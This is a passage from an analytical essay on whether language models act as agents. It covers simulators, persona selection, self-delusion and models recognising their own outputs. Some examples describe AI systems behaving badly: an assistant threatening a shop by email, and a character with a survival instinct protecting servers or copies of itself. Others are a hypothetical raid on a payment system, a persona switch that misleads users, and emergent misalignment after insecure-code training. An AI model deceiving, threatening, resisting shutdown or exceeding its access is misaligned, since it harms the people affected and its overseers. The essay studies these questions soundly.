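During pretraining, the text is also fixed, so the network's forecast about one word doesn't change the next, and nobody uses its predictions as text. An agent that valued accurate prediction for its own sake would want easier text to predict and would resist shutdown because it couldn't predict anything while off, which are both examples of instrumental convergence. Pretraining doesn't reward such behaviour because, like the Scientist AI's training, it never scores a forecast's effects. The idea that a network *wants* to predict well is an extra hypothesis that doesn't follow from its having learned to do so.

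On this account, the threat in Marta's email is a forecast that a letter like hers would go on to include a threat. The forecast affects the shop only because people built a loop that samples tokens and a scaffold that sends them. Similarly, if engineers connect a river forecast to a floodgate, the forecast may cause the gate to open, but we would say that the engineers or the control system opened it.

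The predictor account seems right for the base model in case (a). It fits a post-trained model less well, because the model's probabilities are no longer forecasts of any existing body of text. It also leaves out the characters that people interact with when they use these systems.

### The characters a predictor can produce

Supporters of the simulator account, which dates from 2022, accept that the network is a predictor and consider what happens when we run it in a loop to generate a whole new text that unfolds as such texts usually do. They call the aim of pretraining the "simulation objective". The better a network meets this objective, the harder it is to tell its texts from real ones. Supporters compare the network to a set of physical laws inferred from examples. Anyone who has the laws can work out how a new arrangement of objects will develop, and in a language model the prompt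 is the starting arrangement.

The comparison separates the simulator from what it simulates. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student taking an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student, not to physics. Another student, under the same laws, may get it right. Similarly, the account attributes knowledge, wants and plans to the simulated characters, or simulacra, and not to the network.

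The account also includes the prediction orthogonality thesis, named after Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and goals. It claims that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, and that these agents can pursue them with any degree of competence up to the model's own. A model can accurately predict a miser's next sentence without being a miser. Its predictions also need not help its characters succeed. If stories about overconfident villains usually end in their defeat, the villain will lose in an accurate continuation, however carefully he plans. So we cannot infer that the characters will be harmless because the prediction objective is, or that the network is wicked because a character is.

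In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply this picture to chatbots. The simplest chatbot is a base model that continues a script. The script opens with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, both hidden from the user, and the model plays the assistant's part. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a role in advance, because it never commits to one definite character.

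Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot that keeps no hidden notes doesn't pick one, and its answers only have to fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot might name a teapot, but if the player has it generate that reply again, it might name a lighthouse, which fits the same answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think of the chatbot's character in the same way, as a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. So when an assistant writes "I decided at the start to be firm with the shop", there may have been no such decision. In the game, the model can avoid this problem by writing the object down first, which is possible for models that reason in text before answering.

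Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense". A chatbot "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*". They also deny that getting a chatbot to misbehave reveals the model's true voice, because they think the model has no such voice and is role-playing "all the way down".

Even so, they think it is useful to distinguish kinds of false statement. If a chatbot is making something up, its answer will vary widely when we generate it repeatedly. If it is playing an honest character and its weights contain an error, it will keep giving the same wrong answer. A deceptive character may also be consistent with one listener, but it has to adapt to what different listeners know. A model playing a crooked car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. An investigator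 could catch it by posing as both buyers. These tests work whether or not the network has any intentions of its own.

### Inferring the author's mind

Characters can own actions only if their wants help cause what the model generates. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that they sometimes do. He claims that a language model predicting the next word sometimes infers partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations then influence what the model generates, as an author's state of mind influences what the author writes.

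Andreas's demonstration uses an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, another third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 single-author articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the new articles the network generated, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets. By the fifth token of an article, a simple statistical test on the network's internal activity identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-articles, it produced A-propositions 89% of the time.

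For larger models, Andreas relies on other people's experiments. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a review was favourable. Setting the unit's activity high or low made the generated reviews positive or negative. Li and colleagues edited a model's internal representation so that a beaker counted as empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour it out. Lin and colleagues tested models on questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%.

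These tests were narrow and used models that are now old, and Andreas stresses that such models often failed. He also denies that the encyclopedia network as a whole is an agent, because its beliefs change from one article to the next.

Andreas's experiments don't show that the model has the wants it infers, because it could be in the position of the detective who follows Anscombe's shopper. The detective might guess from the flour and sugar that the man is baking a cake, and write down "eggs" before the man gets to the shelf. The shopper's goal has then influenced the detective's list, but the detective does not want a cake.

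Suppose a grocer delivers whatever the detective writes, and the detective keeps writing what a man baking a cake would buy next, given what has arrived. If the eggs arrive broken, the detective writes "eggs" again. The detective is still only forecasting, but the detective and grocer together are getting the ingredients for a cake and correcting for accidents. Bengio and colleagues conceded that a loop like this can turn a predictor into an agent, and in this case nobody had to write the goal into the prompt.

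### Is a predictor a simulator?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the idea that language models imitate people. He argues that predicting the next word of everything on the internet doesn't stop getting harder at the level of the cleverest person who wrote any of it. For example, there is probably a list online where each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply, but predicting the line requires factoring 8633, and factoring is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Perfectly predicting a writer can therefore take more ability than the writer had. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a network that learned this task ended up thinking as humans do.

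The argument about difficulty is sound, but it concerns the task, not how a given network handles it. A network that cannot factor the number can spread its probability over many candidates and incur the penalty. The simulator account also does not limit the network to the abilities of its characters, since Shanahan and colleagues call the simulator far more powerful, in one sense, than anything it simulates. In the terms of the risk arguments, Yudkowsky's point is about the network's capability and its model of the world. It gives us a reason not to assume that a dull character comes from a dull network, but no reason to think that the network has a goal of its own.

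Other critics doubt that "simulation" describes what happens inside the network. No evidence shows that a network predicts Marta's next sentence by simulating Marta and her surroundings step by step. Defenders reply that by "simulation" they always meant the unfolding text, and that the network supplies only the rule by which the text changes.

That reply seems correct, but it makes the account weaker than it first appears. If "simulator" describes only how texts unfold, and not how the network produces its probabilities, the description can't rule out a hidden planner. The training objective can't rule one out either, because two networks that fit the training text equally well may behave differently on text unlike it. "There is nobody behind the mask" is a reasonable guess about a base model, but confirming it requires evidence about real networks.

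### What post-training does to the character

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and warned that, after further training, the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down. Companies now sell post-trained models, so that warning matters more than it did in 2023.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give the fullest current version of the character view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. A user of Claude is mainly dealing with the Assistant. Another recent piece, *LLMs roleplay characters*, adds that most companies specify only how the Assistant should behave and leave the model to infer what sort of person behaves that way.

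The best evidence for persona selection comes from the odd ways in which training generalises. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This makes more sense if training shifts the model towards the kind of character who would sabotage a customer's code than if it simply teaches a habit, since there would be little reason for a bad coding habit to spread to conversations about humanity. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just doing what the user asked. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

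Some evidence also comes from activity inside networks. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activity of several models that corresponds to being an assistant. It also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful professionals. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find it easier to interpret what a model has kept from pretraining than what it has learned since, which would bias such evidence towards their own view.

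The Assistant may be a stable disposition of the network or just one of many roles it can play. A test with coin flips suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect even the words the model predicts for other speakers. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model gets. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. The text broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the *user's* words. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The preference held up over 50 versions of the test, including some with heads and tails swapped, while the base model usually put the odds near even.

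A pure forecaster should have no preference about how a coin lands, so the result counts against the claim that a post-trained model is still only a predictor. It does not show whether the network itself acquired the preference or the Assistant's traits affect whatever the network writes. But if a preference shapes the output even when the Assistant is not speaking, it is hard to dismiss as just something the Assistant character says.

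The disposition has limits. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can make a model drift away from the Assistant. When a user asked a chatbot to repeat one word endlessly, it eventually produced what looked like raw training text.

Marks and colleagues also ask whether the Assistant is the "locus of agency". By this they mean, roughly, whether the Assistant has preferences about the future, reasons about consequences and acts to bring about the future it prefers, as the risk arguments require. They describe a range of answers. At one end, the network is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and all the agency belongs to the Assistant. In between, a simple mechanism might select which character speaks, and this selection might serve a goal that none of the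 characters has.

Their example of this last possibility is a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know and Alice is never asked. The user is still misled, but an investigator who studied only the characters would find nothing wrong.

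Marks and colleagues do not think current evidence is enough to tell which of these views is right. They expect post-training mostly to reuse characters the network already has, since that is simpler than building a new kind of agent. But they acknowledge that networks can learn to pursue goals from scratch, as programs that mastered Go without human examples did. They also acknowledge that much heavier post-training would give language models more opportunity to do the same.

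### "It is only playing a character"

A performer can act intentionally while playing a character. An actor playing Hamlet does not kill anyone when he stabs Polonius through the curtain, but he really does cross the stage, raise his arm and speak, and he does so intentionally, for the sake of the play and his wages. So the character view does not imply, as some people infer, that nothing really happens except a performance when an AI agent threatens a shop.

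A stage killing is harmless because the sword is blunt, not because the actor is in character. Suppose someone swaps the stage sword for a sharp one, and the actor gives the same performance. He kills his colleague, though not intentionally, because his thrust was intentional only under descriptions such as "playing the scene". If he had noticed the swap and gone ahead, he could hardly defend himself by attributing the killing to Hamlet.

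A mail tool, like the sharp sword, can do real harm during a performance. A threat in a story threatens nobody, because nobody receives it as a threat. But the shop's owner receives a real letter, with no sign that it is fiction. Similarly, Shanahan and colleagues write that if a role-playing agent deceived a user into sending real money to a real bank account, it would be "little consolation" to learn that the agent was only playing a role. They are just as worried about an agent that plays a character with an instinct for survival. The character could do harm by trying to protect certain servers, every running copy of the system, or just the present conversation, depending on what the text leads it to count as itself.

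The comparison is weak in one respect, because Hamlet has an actor and a language model may not. The actor has his own beliefs and purposes, and he can drop the role if the theatre catches fire. He can also abuse the role, like the actor Marks and colleagues imagine, who has Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. If a network contains anything like this actor, then playing the Assistant is something it does, and the threat to the shop is part of its action. If it does not, as Shanahan and colleagues believe, the excuse that it was only pretending is no better, because pretending requires someone who knows that it is a pretence. Without an actor, the system's representation of what a character wants still leads to real emails, and there is nobody behind the character who could stop when the harm turns out to be real.

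So the claim that "it is only playing a character" can at most show that the action belongs to some candidate other than the character, or that the action was not intentional under a given description. It does not show that the system is safe. If the representation of a character's goal determines which tools the system calls, the goal that the risk arguments require is present for as long as the role lasts.

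### Is there one agent to judge?

All this assumes that we can say where one agent ends and another begins, which Perrier and Bennett (2025) doubt in *Position*. They argue that before we can credit anything with plans, we must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings (identifiability), follow it through a session (continuity), recognise it again in the next session (persistence) and describe it without contradiction (consistency). Humans meet these conditions more or less automatically because they have a body and mind, and companies meet them through the law.

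Language models make all four uncertain. The network keeps no record of earlier conversations, random sampling can give different answers to the same question, and small changes in wording can produce large changes in behaviour. The system also receives everything as text, including the description of what it is supposed to be. Perrier and Bennett argue that adding memory does not fix this, because stored notes are only more text in the prompt. If Marta and her brother each have an assistant, and the two assistants share a network and some of their notes, it is unclear whether there are two agents or one. Tools leave a clearer record of what happened, but two assistants can share those too.

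Perrier and Bennett consider the reply that people vary too, yet we don't doubt their agency. They answer that a person stays the same person however anyone describes them, whereas a new description in the prompt can change what a language model agent is. This difference is real, but it matters more for some judgements than for others. A company that relies on an assistant for a year needs to know that it is dealing with the same assistant. Whether one email was an action depends on what produced that email, so the agent may only need to stay the same for the ten-minute run that produced it. Randomness doesn't settle whether an output was an action either, since someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants still goes to dinner on purpose. Unstable identity is also no reason to think an agent is safe, because it makes the agent harder to predict.

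Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), go further and deny that agency is a property of a model. They draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that people grant or refuse agency to one another, and now to machines, in particular social settings. In one study, some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. On this view, there is no fact about which group was right, and talk of models becoming "more agentic" makes no sense. Such talk may also be convenient for companies, which could blame their "agents" when something goes wrong.

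Timaite and Castelle adopt a definition of agency with two parts, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something and anticipating others' reactions. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, and having rights and duties. They find little accountability in today's systems. Blaming an assistant seems pointless if it cannot learn from the blame, and few people would give an assistant a present and expect something in return.

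They also criticise deception experiments in which the researchers' prompt includes a line such as "You want to achieve X". They argue that such a prompt already treats the model as an agent, so it is no surprise when the model appears to scheme. The criticism is fair if the experiment is meant to reveal a goal the model already had, but it has less force if the question is what a system will do once someone gives it a goal, as Marta did.

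The relational view works well for the court's question about who should pay, but less well for judging danger because of its own definition. Accountability depends on how other people treat a system, but flexibility is a set of capacities, which we can test without asking whether anyone holds the system to account. If the shop refuses to pay and Marta's assistant gets into the shop's payment system and takes the money, the shop has lost it whether or not anyone treats the assistant as an agent. To predict whether the assistant would do this, we would have to test the scaffolded system with the post-trained model running inside it. Testing the network alone would leave out the tools and the instructions, and studying the Assistant's personality could miss a mechanism like the one that switches from Alice to Bob.

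## Does the model treat its output as evidence or as its own doing?

When an assistant writes an email, its input at each step includes the words it has just produced. Suppose Marta forgets to mention when she bought her kettle, and the assistant writes "I bought a kettle from you on 3 March". The assistant only drew that date from a list of likely tokens, so it isn't evidence of when she bought the kettle. It would be if Marta had typed it herself, because she was there.

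A predictor treats all the text so far as evidence about whoever wrote it, including what the writer knew. An agent treats its own past choices as things it did, so it can't learn from them any facts it didn't know when it chose. A system that treats its guess of "3 March" as Marta's testimony may go on to assure the shop that she is within the 30-day return period, whereas a system that treats the date as its own guess has a reason to look for the receipt.

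### Conditioning and intervening

Statisticians distinguish between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the season affects both how long a farmer's sprinkler runs and how much it rains. Days on which the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes will tend to come from certain seasons, so the running time is evidence about rain. But if the farmer sets the sprinkler to ten minutes regardless of the season, the running time gives no information about rain.

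In the first case, the probability of a slippery pavement is P(slippery | ten minutes), and computing it is called conditioning. In the second case, it is P(slippery | do(ten minutes)), where "do" marks an intervention. This intervention cuts the link between the sprinkler and its usual cause, the season, and leaves every other link unchanged.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies this distinction to models that generate their own input. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize, with equal probability, and the other contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

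Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, and A the number of the box the expert opens. The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert chooses, and once the expert opens box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there.

Now let the model choose. It draws box 1 at random, and this choice becomes part of its input. If the model conditions on the choice, Bayes' rule gives

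P(Θ=1 | A=1) = P(A=1 | Θ=1) P(Θ=1) / [P(A=1 | Θ=1) P(Θ=1) + P(A=1 | Θ=2) P(Θ=2)]

= (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If it had drawn box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2 instead. Whichever box it draws will contain a frog half the time.

The error is in the term P(A=1 | Θ=2) = 0, which describes an expert who never opens the wrong box. The model chose without knowing Θ, so its probability of choosing box 1, call it q, was the same wherever the prize was. Treating the choice as an intervention puts q in both places, and it cancels:

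P(Θ=1 | do(A=1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The probability of a prize is then also 1/2, which is correct. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. It happens because a hidden fact, the location of the prize, influenced both the expert's choices and the results in the training records. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from its own act of opening it.

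The records alone are not enough to determine which formula to use. Suppose a host had waited for the expert to choose and then put the prize in the chosen box. The records would be the same, but choosing box 1 would cause the prize to be there, so the intervention formula would also give 1. To handle its own choices correctly, a system needs information about causes, not just correlations.

### Longer sequences

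Self-delusion can get worse over a series of choices. Another example from Ortega and colleagues uses five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imperfect expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator of this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it conditions on the choice, the probability rises to 33%. This is because it treats its own choice as the expert's, and an expert would be six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it were the best. That false evidence outweighs the evidence from the loss.

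Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The conditioning imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. In one run it chose machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. The intervening imitator tried several machines in every run and ended up mostly choosing the best one.

With language, the hidden fact can be anything the human writer knew or intended. Suppose a user supplies the first and third words of a text and the model supplies the second. If θ stands for what the user knows, conditioning on all three words gives

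P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | θ, x₁) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

while treating the model's own word as an intervention gives

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

The second formula drops the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁), through which the model's word counted as evidence of what the user knows. In Marta's email, x₂ would be the invented date.

The two formulas give the same result when the input already determines the hidden fact. If the assistant has read Marta's receipt, the date in its email adds no information, so conditioning on that date does no harm. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to matter most when the input is ambiguous and the system cannot find out more.

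They also propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The model makes its own choice, and then an expert reveals what the expert would have chosen at that point. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability. This requires an expert who is present and knows the hidden fact. A fixed collection of old records, like the one used in pretraining, isn't enough, because once the model departs from a record, nobody can tell how the expert would have continued.

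### Training on the model's own attempts

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a remedy that needs no expert. In their game, a player opens a padlock by flipping switches, one per turn, until all fifteen match a secret code. The first ten settings in the code were the same in every game, and the last five varied. They trained a small network on the games of experts who knew the whole code and never needed more than fifteen flips. The network could learn the first ten settings but could not know the last five.

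The network also learned from the experts that flipping the last switches leads to an open lock. When it played by itself, it flipped them more or less blindly and still predicted that the lock would open. The researchers measured this delusion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, by comparing the network's probability that the lock was now open with the true probability. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and here it was 1.3863.

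The researchers then had the network play many games, labelled the unsuccessful ones as failures and trained it further on these games. The delusion measure fell to 0.1773, about an eighth of what it had been, but the network's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. So the further training mainly corrected the network's forecasts of what its own flips would achieve, and did little to improve the flips. Learning from the experts had still helped, since a network trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

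The remedy works because the network's flips, unlike the experts', are unrelated to the hidden part of the code. In records of the network's own games, flipping the last switches often fails, so a network that predicts those records accurately has the right probabilities. Ordinary conditioning on these records gives the same answer as the intervention formula. A network that accurately predicts games it played can therefore stop treating its own flips as evidence about the code, even if it contains nothing like the thought "I did that".

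The padlock network improved because its new records were labelled with whether the lock had opened. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is simply added back to its training data, further training will confirm its delusions. For Marta's assistant, the equivalent label would record whether its invented dates matched the receipts. Training it on which emails won refunds would not correct the dates, and might even reinforce invented ones that helped win a refund.

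Douglas and colleagues found a related flaw in how predictors treat their future choices. In a three-round game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. Two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few players who started with a diamond went on to pick two more. So if we ask the model for a winner's first move, it picks a heart with probability 2/3. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would always pick two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did.

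The model chooses its first move as if someone else, probably a bad player, will make its later moves. A person who plans to play three diamonds relies on playing the second and third themselves. Training the model on its own winning games also fixes this. In this game, each round of training raises the probability of starting with a diamond, from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and on towards 1. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of such training raised a network's average score when it moved first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½.

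More data of the old kind and a bigger network would not remove either flaw, because even a perfect predictor of the original players has both. But Douglas and colleagues used small networks in toy games and left language models for later work.

### Do language models follow their own mistakes?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on keeping a running total of numbers over many turns. The researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, then scored each later addition separately so that an old error in the total didn't make a correct addition count as wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. This happened even with very large models, which handled long histories well when they contained no errors.

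A predictor that reads its history as evidence about the writer should behave this way, since a writer who has made many mistakes will probably make more. Sinha and colleagues describe the effect as a drift towards a personality that makes errors. It disappeared in Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That training may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the sum right. But these models no longer had their earlier reasoning in the input and didn't refer back to old answers, which could explain the result just as well.

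In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to take a side on controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor employees, and then inserted the opposite view into the conversation. The models switched sides in 18% of answers when that view was presented as the user's opinion, and in 28% when it was presented as their own earlier reply. An agent that had simply chosen to write "yes" would learn nothing from that choice about whether monitoring is acceptable. The higher rate could therefore mean that the models mistook their own reply for evidence, but it could also reflect a push for consistency, since people also stick to positions they have taken in public.

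A model can recognize a mistake and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft for the Game of 24, a number puzzle, and looked only at the cases in which they had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without the draft, while models in the Nemotron family partly recovered and sometimes did better than without it.

In these experiments, researchers supplied much of the text attributed to the models. A system that could tell its own words from imitations might have good reason to treat them differently, so we need to know whether language models can tell them apart.

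### From simulation to enaction

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) argue in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-training changes how a model reacts to its own text. During pretraining, recognising its own outputs doesn't help a model. They suggest that after post-training, the model may "enact" the Assistant rather than merely simulate it, so that its internal state determines what the Assistant will write next.

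Their main measure is entropy, which is how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text.

To rule out the possibility that chat replies are just easier to predict than web pages, Asvin G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models from different developers answer the same twenty questions, then ran each model over all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, the other models would have predicted them more easily too. The base version of Llama showed no such advantage on text written by its post-trained version.

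The advantage was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. The researchers used OLMo-3 to see which stage of post-training produces it, because the developers of this 32-billion-weight model have published versions from each stage. The base version had no advantage. Training on examples of good replies produced one, but only when the text appeared in the Assistant's turn. Training on preferences between replies extended it to text in the user's turn and text with no chat format. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers increased it further.

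The effect also holds for characters other than the default. When all five models were told to write as pirates, or as scientists, each still had the lowest entropy on its own text. But in Llama, entropy was lowest of all when the default Assistant both wrote and read the text.

Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. A token's surprise, S, is the same quantity as the penalty in pretraining, −log p. The researchers added single tokens to a text, some expected and some not, and measured how the next forecast changed. The result was roughly

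ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Entropy rose after a token that was more surprising than the model's forecast implied, and fell after a less surprising one. The sensitivity a was similar in the base and post-trained models. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy therefore fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Patterns of activity inside Llama also track surprise, and pushing this activity towards higher surprise raised entropy.

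### Planned topics and planted words

Asvin G. and Lindsey next looked for plans. They sampled fifty answers to each of eight prompts that left the topic open, such as one asking the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. On all eight, the post-trained model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model did.

The researchers then used a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's reply as if the model had written it. For haggis, the prefill was "Haggis is", which is how the model naturally began an answer on that subject. The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when these words followed the open question about food than when they followed a request to describe haggis. The same was true for all eight subjects. In the base model, the effect was reversed, perhaps because naming a dish only narrows down an open question.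 The post-trained model behaved as if the prefill had interrupted something already under way.

Finally, the researchers told Llama that there was a 50% chance that someone had written the start of its reply, then had it answer a question and judge whether its reply had been prefilled. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the network's stored record of the open question with its record of the matching specific question, so that "Haggis is" fitted the question. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

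The reverse change produced false alarms. The model had chosen its own topic and correctly reported no prefill, but after the researchers swapped in the record of a question about something else, it reported one. They achieved this in all eight subjects for at least one choice of when to make the swap. So the verdict seems to depend on comparing the reply with what the network had stored about the question. It does not depend on the surprise patterns, because changing only that part of the activity left the verdict alone. (Whether such a report is self-knowledge is a further question.)

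### What recognition adds

These results count against the idea that a post-trained model treats the Assistant's words like any other speaker's. They are also evidence that the model distinguishes its own words from others', which correct intervention requires. Ortega and colleagues point out that a word the model observes and the same word when the model produces it must work as two different symbols, so that the model can treat them differently. Three yes-or-no words can form eight different histories, or 64 if each word could come from either source.

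A model that recognises its own text may still wrongly treat it as evidence. We would expect lower entropy about the next word both from an agent carrying out a plan and from a deluded predictor. In the prize-or-frog game, for example, the deluded model becomes *more* certain after its own choice. To tell the two apart, we would have to measure the model's certainty about the hidden fact. After the assistant has made up "3 March", we could check whether it gives a higher probability to finding that date on the receipt. It should not, however sure it is of its next few words. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test this.

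Recognition also appeared at a puzzling stage. Training on examples of good replies was enough to produce it, although the model does not see the results of its own choices at that stage. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a cascade in which training makes the model more confident in Assistant-style text, so its replies contain fewer surprises, which makes it more confident still. This could happen without the model representing the text as its own doing. The experiment with interrupted topics is better evidence for enaction, since it suggests that the network had settled on something before it wrote the first word.

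The study used simple prompts, and its models were already well behind the best available when it was published. In an agent's run, the model's own words alternate with web pages, error messages and other people's emails, and the study does not show whether a model would still recognize its own words among them.

### A correct answer without a goal

A system could pass this test perfectly without having any goals. A short program that applies the intervention formula to the two boxes will output 1/2 every time, with no preference about who gets the frog. The Scientist AI is a more ambitious example, since Bengio and colleagues intend it to forecast even the effects of its own outputs.

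For the arguments about dangerous agents, the test therefore measures part of a system's competence, not whether it has a goal. A system that mistakes its guesses for facts will plan badly, so avoiding that mistake makes it better at getting Marta's £40 and, if it tries, at getting round anyone in its way. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately leave such flaws in a system, so that the agents it simulates stay wrong about what they control. That could limit what the agents can do, but the flaws also make the system worse at its job, so developers who train it on results will tend to remove them. A deluded system can also do harm. For example, the imitator that kept playing machine 3 lost money because it was overconfident.

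A system can also fail the test and still be an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions, plan ahead and pursue rewards, but treat their choices as evidence. Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. Each copy gets more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention will betray, while one that treats it as evidence reasons that its copy will probably make the same choice, and so cooperates. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, but they don't dispute that the cooperating agent is acting. The paper also cites work in game theory according to which this kind of reasoning describes human decisions more accurately than the standard theory does.

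People also learn from their own acts in more ordinary ways. If I find "butter" on a shopping list in my handwriting, I conclude that we have run out, because I must have looked in the fridge when I wrote it. I wrote the word myself, but it is still good evidence about the butter once I have forgotten what I saw.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) counts a language model's tool call as an intervention only if the model sets the variable independently of its usual causes. Suppose Marta's assistant sends reminders only when the shop's website shows that a refund is on its way. Its log will show refunds arriving after reminders, and if the assistant reads only the log in a later session, it may conclude that the reminders caused the refunds.

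The same problem affects the notes that a scaffold keeps between sessions. A model that reads the note "kettle bought on 3 March" should rely on the date if it copied the date from the receipt in an earlier session, and ignore it if it made the date up. The same model wrote the note in both cases, and the wording doesn't show which happened.

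## Predictions that make themselves true

A forecast can bring about what it forecasts. If a newspaper reports that a bank is about to fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Some philosophers think intentions work in much the same way. On their view, an intention is a belief about what one is going to do that helps cause one to do it. If they are right, predicting and acting are closer than they look in Anscombe's example, where a shopper's list directs the shopping and a detective's list records it. A language model whose forecasts make themselves true might then count as acting.

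### Intention as a kind of belief

Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have defended versions of this view, which philosophers call cognitivism about intention. Marušić and Schwenkler defend a strong form of it in *Intending is Believing*. On their account, Marta's intention to write to the shop is just her belief, based on reasoning about what to do, that she will write to it. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, summarises Velleman's version as the view that an intention is a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief.

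Beliefs like this are unusual because the facts do not determine which one to hold. If Marta believes that she will ask for a refund, she will ask for one and be right, and the same is true if she believes that she will ask for a new kettle.

The belief theory would explain why it is irrational to intend to be in both London and Paris at noon, since the two beliefs can't both be true. It would also explain how people plan around their intentions. If Marta intends to be home at six, she can tell her brother to come then, because she believes she will be there. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, presents the theory as a response to Bratman, whose account doesn't easily explain either point.

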